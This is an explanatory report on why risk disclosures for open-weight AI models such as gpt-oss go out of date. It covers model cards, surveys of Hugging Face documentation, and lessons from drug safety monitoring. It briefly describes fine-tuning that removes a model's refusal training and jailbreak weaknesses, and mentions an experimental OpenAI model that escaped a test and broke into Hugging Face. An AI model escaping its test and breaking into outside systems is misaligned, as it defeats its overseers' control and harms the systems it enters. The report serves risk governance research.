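# Updating risk disclosures for released open-weight AI models, and whether they work

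## What open-weight models are and why their risk disclosures go out of date

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, usually with some account of the risks they tested for and what they found. People keep learning about the weights after they are published, even though the weights themselves don't change, so an account that was accurate at release can mislead someone who reads it a year later.

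A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw access, moderate use or see what people do with the model, according to a report on widely available weights by the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy. Taking the files off a website helps little, because people who already have them can pass them on. Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. When someone finds a new weakness in an open-weight model, its developer can repair only the next version and tell people about the old one, whereas a company that runs a closed model can repair the weakness for all its users at once.

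People also alter the weights they download. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data barely covered. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines several models into one. All of these take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. The results are derivatives of the original model, and some lack its safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, because fine-tuning can remove them. Anyone who removes them can distribute the altered model freely.

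### From the developer to the end user

OpenAI's release of two models on August 5, 2025 shows how open-weight models can spread. The models, gpt-oss-120b (117 billion weights) and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, answer questions, write code and use software tools. OpenAI had quantized most of the weights to a little over four bits each, so the larger model runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The licence permits commercial use and modification.

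OpenAI posted the files for *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, where developers share models. By September 2025, the model's page showed 3.6 million downloads in a month. This isn't a count of users, since one company's servers may download the same files many times. The page also listed 139 derivatives: 62 fine-tuned versions, 54 quantized versions, 21 adapters (small add-on sets of weights), and two merges.

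From the hub, the original model or a derivative may pass to an inference host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. This is a large business. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). A deployer, such as a bank that wants an assistant for its customers, rents the model from a host or downloads a copy. The bank's customers, at the end of this chain, may not know which model is answering them.

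Several of these parties can change how the model behaves. A host can let deployers add their own instructions to every prompt, and if the host handles this feature badly, deployers could bypass the model's safeguards. Deployers also decide which tools the model can use. None of these parties has to notify OpenAI, and OpenAI has no list of them to contact.

### The model card

Developers usually disclose a model's risks in a model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every trained model come with a record of one or two pages, with nine sections covering basic details, intended uses, test results, ethical considerations, caveats and other topics. They were concerned that companies had put flawed systems into use and that the flaws came out only when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that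 commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The card would report results separately for different groups of people, and its section on unsuitable uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys.

Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better, so they concluded that a model card needs updating "with each new model release". That schedule works for a service whose owner keeps replacing the model. It is wrong for an open-weight model, because people can learn more about the weights they have already downloaded without any new release. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and suggested outside audits as a complement.

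OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) runs past thirty pages, far longer than the two-page original. The model's Hugging Face page, also called a "model card", is much shorter and mostly covers installation. It has no section on risks, only a link to the full card. It does repeat one caution from the full card, that deployers should not show end users the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. The full card explains that this text can contain falsehoods and material that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, but the Hugging Face page omits this reason.

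### What changes when the weights do not

A test for a dangerous capability shows the minimum a model can do. If testers cannot get a model to break into a simulated computer, someone with better prompts or more attempts may still manage it later with the same weights. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its results on hacking puzzles "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

Much of the later improvement comes from the software around the model, often called a harness, which lets it run programs, open files and work through a long task by itself. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the harness. Measured differences for gpt-oss are small so far. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a page of Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, lists the same weights at 11.11% on one hard benchmark with one harness and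 at 8.89% with another. Those figures would fit five and four tasks solved out of 45, so the gap could be a single task. Even so, people can run old weights in any harness written later.

Safeguards can also turn out to be weaker than they looked. Developers test them against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, but can only test the jailbreaks they know or can think of. Real use then produces failures that nobody had tested for, as it did with face recognition. More generally, the NTIA wrote in its report that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might arise only after release.

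Derivatives add a different problem, since a model card that is accurate for the original can be wrong about the modified copy someone is using. OpenAI ran its evaluations of gpt-oss at one level of quantization and its worst-case tests on the larger model only. The 54 other quantizations may behave much the same, but the card doesn't show whether they do. If someone fine-tunes a version to remove its refusals, the card's refusal scores are false for that version.

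### The worst-case study and its date

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets a "High" threshold for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The released model fell below the threshold. Because outsiders can retrain an open model, OpenAI also asked how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it.

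Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) produced such a version inside OpenAI and never released it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they concluded that it remained, on average, below OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below High in biology and cybersecurity. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests, while on others the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Releasing the original model might therefore add a little biological capability to what was already available. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided.

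OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was small, its tools were simple, some of the margins of error were several points wide, and it had not given the rival open models the same treatment. The outside review was also limited. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI treated a change as in scope only if it could be made within 14 business days using obtainable data. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations across all its outside reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the twelve marked as most urgent. It listed future estimates of the cost of such retraining as an item for follow-up. These limits don't discredit the study, which went well beyond the common practice of testing only the model as released, but they do mean that its result was the best available by a deadline in the summer of 2025.

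The comparison with other open models went out of date fastest, starting before publication. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that assessed the biological risk, found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of that model. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and, because of those two, concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished the card a few weeks earlier, it might have concluded that the advance was significant.

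Open-weight models kept improving after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Within months, Kimi K2 Thinking had improved on the best earlier open-weight models, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, which makes it roughly level with the best closed models of August 2025. By that August, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. CAISI's estimate combines many benchmarks and isn't a biology result, but it fits the warning by Wallace and colleagues that even small open models could reach High if progress continued. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and CAISI judged its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from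 February.

Since the gpt-oss card was published, later rivals have lowered the model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what attackers already have. They do not lower its absolute risk, and Wallace and colleagues cautioned that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could still bring open models to a dangerous level. People also keep using a model after a better one appears. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

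| Statement in the gpt-oss card | What it depended on | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| The released model is below High | Tests and harnesses of mid-2025, which give lower bounds | Harnesses and testing methods can improve |
| A retrained version is also below High in biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI's methods, data and tools at the time | The same, plus any fall in the cost of retraining |
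| The release does not significantly advance open models in biology | A comparison with DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 | Stronger open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |
| Resistance to known jailbreaks is about equal to that of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model | The jailbreaks in one test set | Outside researchers reported further failures in September 2025 |
| OpenAI cannot revoke access to the weights | Nothing that changes with time | Still true |

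The September findings concern the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports several failure modes that an attacker could exploit, with severe consequences. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a search for weaknesses that appear only when the model works as an agent with tools. Neither paper plainly contradicts the card, but a revision would have added specific failures to OpenAI's general admission that both models were worse than o4-mini at following a deployer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.64 and o4-mini scored 0.92.

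There is no sign that OpenAI made an update. In June 2026, the card on OpenAI's site still had only its original date and no history of changes, and the September copy opened with the same date and text. In November 2026, OpenAI's page for the worst-case study still had the abstract and date from August 2025. OpenAI could have edited the text without changing the date, but an unannounced edit would be little use to someone who read the card in 2025.

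The hub made it easy to publish a revision. By October 2025, the file history of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository recorded 17 sets of changes, including corrections to the template that formats conversations and to a setting that controls when the model stops. OpenAI was maintaining the software around the weights, but the model's card on the hub had last changed about two months earlier, close to the release.

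### Who a warning is for

OpenAI wrote the gpt-oss card largely for deployers acting in good faith. OpenAI told them that they might need their own safeguards, and that written instructions would stop fewer jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini. A deployer who learns this can filter the model's output, train the model further or choose another one. A good revision for these deployers describes both the problem and the remedy.

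Defenders and governments may never run the model themselves. A hospital's security team needs to know what attackers can now do, whichever model the hospital uses, and a government needs to know when open models cross a threshold that calls for preparation. These readers also have other sources. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, described a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models that used gpt-oss as one of four American models for comparison. Defenders sometimes deploy open-weight models too. Hall reported that after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

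People who intend to misuse a model can also read its risk disclosure. They can ignore its warnings, and detailed warnings could help them. When Wallace and colleagues published their study, they judged that a high-level description was worth the risk but decided not to release the retrained weights. How warnings affect overall misuse is a separate question from whether they help honest deployers, and a revision could do well on one and badly on the other.

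A warning about a new risk changes what a deployer does only if six steps succeed. First, someone inside or outside the developer must notice the problem and gather enough evidence to be believed. Second, the developer must be obliged to revise its disclosure or choose to do so. Third, the revision must make clear what changed, which versions are affected and what to do. Fourth, it must reach the people running the model, including those who downloaded it months ago or rent a derivative from a host, because even a perfectly written revision has no effect if they never receive it. Fifth, they must read it, and sixth, they must act on it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, only about a quarter of warnings would change anything (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% is illustrative, and the real rates surely differ from step to step.

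## What current disclosures say and how often they are revised

About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, and most of the cards that exist contain nothing specific about risk. The hub stores each card as a README.md file alongside the model's weights. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted these files across the whole site as of December 22, 2025, and found that 753,881 of 2,305,649 models had none.

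*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found almost the same share among 1.86 million models, 67% of which had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, less than a page to cover installation, training data, licence, test results and any warnings.

### What the surveys counted

Popular models are better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026 for safety-related words, using a list based on the US standards agency's catalogue of generative AI risks. All but two of the models had a card (99.6%), and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

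That last figure would have been about 40% if Chae and colleagues had counted Alibaba's published use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. They left the policy out because neither the cards nor the licences mention it, which was the right choice for assessing what a deployer learns from a card.

Two smaller samples point the same way. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues read 18 popular model cards and found that 12 included something about intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards for models of many types and sizes. About 65% had a safety evaluation section and about 60% had a section on bias.

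Surveys of the whole hub give far lower numbers. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found a section on risks in about 64,000 of them, or 14%. Of those sections, 96% repeated the content of 2,672 cards. An earlier survey by Liang and colleagues, as summarised in *RiskRAG*, found such sections in 17% of about 32,000 cards, and in 39% for the hundred most-downloaded models. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure, with risk documentation in 2.2% of 456,545 repositories. It started with the 700,072 repositories on the hub in June 2024, removed the gated ones whose contents were private, and kept those that were usable as they stood.

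| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields, found by keyword | 75.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards, February 2026 | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risk or misuse | 12 of 18 |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards of varied types | A safety evaluation section | About 65% |
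| Liang and colleagues | About 32,000 cards | A section on risks and limitations | 17% |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards, July 2024 | A risk section, filled in or not | 14% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable projects, June 2024 | Risk text, with placeholders removed | 2.2% |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 75% and 2% comes from whose models the researchers looked at. Individuals had uploaded about 88% of the projects that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, and only 5.5% of the projects had been built into any application on the hub. In February 2026, Wu and colleagues found 967,002 models on the site that were at least six months old and not trivially small, but only 66,909 of these had at least two likes. A percentage for the whole hub therefore mostly describes models that hardly anyone besides the uploader has noticed. A company choosing a model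 is more likely to see the kind of card that Chae and colleagues sampled.

The gap between 14% and 2.2% comes instead from how the two studies treated placeholder text. Hugging Face offers a template for model cards, and some training software inserts it automatically, with a phrase such as "More information needed" under the heading for risks. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded these placeholders, while Rao and colleagues counted any card with a risk section, even if it held only a placeholder.

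*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reconciles the two by breaking down 64,116 cards with risk sections, apparently the same ones that Rao and colleagues used. In 52,983 of them, the uploader had left the default template untouched. About 1,465 more pointed to another card or otherwise lacked real risk content. The remaining 9,668 cards are 2.1% of 450,000. The match with 2.2% is partly coincidental, because Chakraborti and colleagues also counted projects that had no card. Still, two teams using different methods both found roughly ten thousand models with real risk text in mid-2024.

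The breakdown also shows that most of the repetition behind the 96% figure is the blank template, rather than developers copying one another's warnings. Developers do copy as well, and removing duplicates from the 9,668 cards left only the same 2,672.

Templates seem to have made risk sections common, but actual risk text is still uncommon. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* counts 4,546 risk sections in a snapshot of model cards up to 2022, 92% of them with real content. By 2024 there were fourteen times as many sections, but only 15% had real content, and the number of cards with actual risk text had a little more than doubled. Anyone who checks only for a risk heading would pass tens of thousands of cards that have no risk text.

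Popular models have longer cards than obscure ones, but among models popular enough to have a proper card, greater popularity doesn't bring users more safety information. Wu and colleagues found that the most popular tenth of their models had median card lengths of 451 words (by downloads) and 483 (by likes), against 230 to 240 for the unpopular group. Chae and colleagues found no relation between downloads and the depth of documentation, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. Both findings can be true because Wu and colleagues measured length and compared well-known models with obscure ones, while Chae and colleagues counted governance-related words and looked only within the top 500, where nearly every model has a card.

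### What the risk text covers

Among the top 500 models, the amount of safety language in a card depends more on the developer than on the number of downloads. Chae and colleagues found that cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while those for Qwen models used few. They also complained that safety sections often consist of statements such as "may generate harmful content", with no tests, observed failures or description of when safeguards weaken. Such statements give deployers very little to act on and could stay in place for years without becoming false.

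The safety and bias sections surveyed in *AI Transparency Atlas* were also often superficial. About 35% of the risks in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* concern a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the model may do its job badly or unreliably. These risks are useful to know about, but the gpt-oss worst-case study examined a different kind.

Keyword counts can both overstate and understate what developers disclose. Chae and colleagues found terms related to information security in 288 cards and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in 256, but a word search doesn't distinguish test results from disclaimers. It also misses documents published elsewhere. OpenAI's hub page for gpt-oss-120b, for example, would score poorly because its risk findings are in the separate full card. The surveys are therefore a fair guide to what someone sees on the hub, but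 not to everything a large developer has published.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares ten leading open-weight developers, chosen by downloads of models they released in 2025. Documentation for six of the ten models covered data curation, meaning the removal of dangerous or unwanted material before training. The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 gave it one to three sentences, while Granite 3.3's had whole sections on it. Developers rarely disclosed whether they had tried to remove a model's safeguards, or how well the safeguards held. OpenAI was an exception, as it disclosed its attempt to build a worst-case version of gpt-oss.

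Developers have no obvious incentive to write more about risks. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people who fill in model cards found the risk section the longest and hardest to complete. They also analysed 789 models from a competitive leaderboard. After they adjusted for size, team and other features, a model with accuracy one standard deviation higher had about half the odds of having its risks documented. Only about 69 of those models had any risk documentation, so the estimate rests on few cases, and it doesn't show that competition caused developers to leave risks out. In a larger sample of 7,092 projects, developers who reported some evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of also reporting risks, which makes sense because developers who haven't tested a model have little to disclose.

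### How often cards change after upload

The Hugging Face hub keeps a public record of every saved change to a model's files. Each change, called a commit, has a date, an author and a short title. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, collected these records for more than 380,000 models on November 6, 2023. The median model had three commits, and 71% had fewer than five. One commit often just creates the repository, so a model with three may have had little done to it beyond uploading the weights and adding a card.

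The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days. This difference suggests that most commits come in a burst while somebody is uploading the model, and that a minority come months later. Counting every edit to a card as a revision would therefore mostly measure work on the first version.

Castaño and colleagues also sorted 2.76 million commits by purpose. They classed 89.3% as "perfective", which includes routine updates and small improvements, and 2.46% as purely corrective, such as fixing a bug or a typing error. They relied on commit messages, and a developer who adds a serious warning may well title the commit "Update README.md", which would put it in the perfective group. The 2.46% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of how often developers correct their risk disclosures, or even as an upper limit.

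A follow-up study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), came closer to separating late edits from early ones. It used a language model to sort 235,128 commits from about 50,000 models into finer categories. Changes to user-facing documentation tended to fall in the first phase of a model's history. But 40% of commits made more than a week after the previous one changed the documentation, a higher share than at shorter intervals.

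This percentage is mildly encouraging, but it is a share of late commits, not of models. It could be high even if only one model in twenty received any late edits. The phases are also defined by counting commits, so a model's "first phase" might last an hour or a year. Finally, the categories don't separate risk text from other documentation, so a new warning is counted the same way as a corrected link or an extra code example.

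The same follow-up covered 127 models with at least five tagged releases each. A tagged release is a version that the developer has deliberately marked for users. Of the roughly 1,200 releases, 1,044 changed the documentation. Developers who tag releases evidently rewrite their descriptions, though these projects are unusually well kept.

Laufer and colleagues took a single snapshot of the hub and compared each original model's card with the cards of its derivatives. A derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, roughly 5,000 characters shorter on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. This suggests that people who modify a model usually write a new, shorter card or let software write one, so a warning in the original card may be missing even from the cards of direct derivatives. Because the study used a single snapshot,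 it doesn't show whether anyone edited the original card after release.

No published study appears to have counted revisions made because someone found a new risk. Existing studies count commits, README edits or documentation edits, which are all much broader categories. Researchers could use the hub's records to count these revisions by taking the few thousand cards with real risk text, extracting the edits made more than, say, a month after upload, and reading what changed. Such revisions are probably rare, since few cards have risk text to revise and few models receive late edits of any kind.

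### Changes to the weights themselves

A developer can replace the weight files in a repository without changing its name or model card, so people who downloaded the earlier files have a different model from people who download the current ones. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files did not appear in either the version given in the model's name or its documentation.

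Model names are a poor guide to what changed, even when they contain a version number. Ajibode and colleagues found 148 different naming practices and no official versioning scheme on the hub. In ordinary software, a move from version 1 to version 2 usually signals a bigger change than a move from 1.0 to 1.1. For these models, major versions involved more changes than minor ones on average (31 against 10), but the kinds of change didn't differ significantly, and they suspect that developers often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

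A warning that "version 1.1 is affected" is useful only if deployers can tell whether they have version 1.1. The hub gives every commit a unique code that identifies the exact files, and developers can attach a version tag to it. Deployers can later match this code to a warning if they recorded it at download, but they may have to guess which version they have if they kept only the model's name.

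### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Companies that run models for others can change them at any time, and their customers may not notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change silent if it affects how the system behaves and the company does not disclose it with a named version and date. Such a change could be new weights, a new safety filter or altered hidden instructions. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

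The scorecard has 29 questions, covering version names, change logs, retirement of old models, and whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model on sale. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because some questions did not apply to Cohere. One person scored the companies from public documents, and the second author then checked the evidence, so small differences between companies shouldn't be given much importance.

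The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals. Eight of the nine companies kept a public change log, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. Seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one evaluated. The companies document a model's launch much more consistently than what happens to it afterwards.

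Abraham and Bucknall scored seven inference hosts separately, on four criteria specific to hosting. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three of the four (75%), and Fireworks AI met two (50%). These scores aren't comparable with the 44.4%, which was based on different and far more numerous questions. The most common gap was quantization, as only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served gpt-oss-120b at the roughly four-bit precision that OpenAI had used, while Groq served the same model without stating a precision. A deployer renting from Groq could not tell from public information whether OpenAI's test results applied to the version it was getting.

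Hosts can also keep offering a model after its developer withdraws it. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model from its own service in September 2025, but AWS Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Replicate keeps better records by labeling each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, so a deployer can check later that nothing has changed.

The scorecard excludes open-weight releases that have no associated hosted service because, under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, a silent update can only happen to a model that someone else is running. The 44.4% therefore does not measure how well developers keep open-weight disclosures up to date, although several of the nine companies also release weights. Abraham and Bucknall leave extending the scorecard to open-weight models for future work.

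DeepSeek publishes model weights and also sells access to a hosted service under the name "deepseek-chat". Over nineteen months, that name referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. DeepSeek moved businesses using the hosted service to each new model and described the changes in its release notes. A business that had downloaded the weights at the start still had the first model, and could not have learned from those notes whether a problem had since been discovered in it.

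### What changed in some widely used models

A model's commit history can show why edits were made, at least when the commit titles are informative. OpenAI's later commits to gpt-oss-120b fixed technical files but did not change the model card. Meta's Llama models have a longer record. Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a page from a security company that scans model files, lists commits to one of the most popular Llama models. Contributors added an example of tool use, recorded the model's base model, changed the chat template and configuration, and uploaded a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces.

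None of the listed commit titles mentions a risk, but several are just "Update README.md", and those commits could include a change to the risk section. The dates on the page are from Protect AI's scans, so they show only that a commit existed by then. The tool-use example was in place by November 2024, and the latest README edit by March 2025.

The older Llama 3 model has a similar revision history. According to Protect AI's *meta-llama / Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, contributors corrected the licence label, added a link to the next version of the model and, by September 2025, removed some default settings from the README. The link is helpful to someone choosing which model to download, but much less helpful to someone who has already built a product on the old one.

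xAI did correct a safety disclosure, though for a closed model. Its card for Grok 4.1 explicitly fixes an error in earlier reporting, Abraham and Bucknall note. But xAI put the correction in the card for a new model, where users of an earlier one might never look.

Two other open-weight models had far more commits than usual by November 2023. BLOOM, a multilingual model built by a large research collaboration called BigScience, had 108 from 22 contributors. ChatGLM-6B, from a group at Tsinghua University, had 95. Castaño and colleagues (2023) treat both as cases of real development work, unlike repositories where software saves a new commit at every training step. This suggests that some teams keep working on a repository long after most uploaders stop. However, the study does not report what the commits changed, so it does not show whether either team revised its warnings.

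Copies of a model have their own revision histories, which are usually shorter. The README for QuantFactory's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-GGUF*, a quantized version of Llama 3.1, has only two commits, from July 24 and 26, 2024. Positron AI's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* combines an exact copy of Meta's files at a named commit with a README that Positron AI wrote. Naming the commit is good practice because it lets anyone check which version they have. But if Meta added a warning to its own model card, neither copy's page would show it until that copy's publisher added it by hand.

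## How new risks are found after release

Developers can update a risk disclosure only after someone finds new evidence about the model's risks. Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they also allow products to be released on limited evidence and learn more as people use them. They rely on pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of evidence about harms from medicines already in use. Open-weight models have no equally organised system, though several parts of one exist.

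### Why drug trials miss harms

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the US must first test it on patients and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. A trial like that can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, and it will probably miss a rare one. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 1,000 people (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Even if one did occur, it would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, since liver failure has other causes.

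Downing, Ross and colleagues counted the serious safety events among the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, as Medical Xpress reports in *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). By February 2017, 32% of the drugs had had at least one. There were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US prescription label), 59 public safety alerts and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, which includes the time the FDA spent weighing the evidence before it acted.

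A newer count gives a higher share and a shorter delay. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on indirect measures of benefit, from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the difference comes from counting any new entry in the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which 33 of the drugs received. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had a new boxed warning, an alert or a withdrawal. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, which uses a similarly broad definition, reports that 35 of 37 cancer drugs gained at least one warning after approval, and that the average number per drug rose from 5.1 to 8.5 in ten years.

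Regulators also seem to find more risks where they look harder. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose follow-up studies had to include safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have required those analyses because it already suspected problems, so the extra scrutiny may not explain the whole difference. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies supporting approvals has fallen steadily since 2016, which leaves more to discover after approval.

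### From a suspicion to a signal

The process starts when a doctor suspects that a new drug has harmed a patient, for example by causing an irregular heartbeat. The doctor may report the case to the regulator or the manufacturer, and patients can report too. The FDA's database of these reports, FAERS, held about 24 million at the time of one agency presentation. According to the National Library of Medicine, the FDA is now merging FAERS into a system that it updates daily.

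The FDA then codes each event using terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that a computer can count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" together. Software counts how often each drug appears with each event and flags pairs that are reported unusually often. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends running this analysis on a regular schedule. Validation studies have run it monthly, and some organisations run it more often during a vaccination campaign.

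Reviewers read the flagged reports and check whether the label already lists the harm, whether the timing fits, and whether the patients' other illnesses or drugs could explain it. If they still suspect the product, they have a signal, which is information suggesting a new link between a product and a harm that is strong enough to investigate.

Investigators can then turn to larger data, such as hospital records and insurance claims, which also cover people who took the drug and came to no harm. Doctors' reports work best for rare conditions that drugs often cause. These larger records may be the better place to start for common illnesses, because doctors see heart attacks every week and have little reason to blame a painkiller. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites evidence that a network of health records could have revealed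 the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks about four years before doctors' reports did.

Finally, experts at the regulator decide whether to change the label. The FDA approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014).

### The proportional reporting ratio

A common way to flag drug-harm pairs is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of one drug's reports that mention a harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 50,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug. If liver failure appears in 20 of those 1,000 reports and in 100 of the other 49,000, the PRR is 9.8.

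| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 48,900 | 49,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) / (100/49,000) = 9.8

If liver failure makes up 2% of a new drug's reports but about 0.2% of the reports on other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is about 10. For comparison, *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* gives a real PRR of 8.43 for the cancer drug ribociclib and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm.

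The usual screen flags a pair with a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance a little less than once in twenty tries. The example's chi-square is about 125. The three-report minimum keeps a pair from being flagged because of one or two coincidences.

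If these cut-offs are too high, the screen finds real harms late or never. The European Medicines Agency warns that if they are too low, reviewers get more alarms than they can investigate, spend most of their extra effort on false ones, and take longer to reach real harms. The agency advises each organisation to measure how its rules perform on its own database.

### Why a high ratio does not prove cause

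A PRR of 9.8 doesn't mean that the new drug makes liver failure 9.8 times as likely, because the database contains no count of the people who took the drug. Twenty cases would be one in 500 if 10,000 patients took it and one in 500,000 if ten million did, but the PRR would be 9.8 either way. The FDA tells users of its database that the reports haven't been medically confirmed and cannot show how often a reaction occurs.

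The true number of cases is also likely to be much higher than 20. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed studies that compared reports with the harms found through intensive data collection. A median of 94% went unreported across 37 studies in 12 countries, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. The rate can't serve as a correction, though, because people report some harms far more readily than others.

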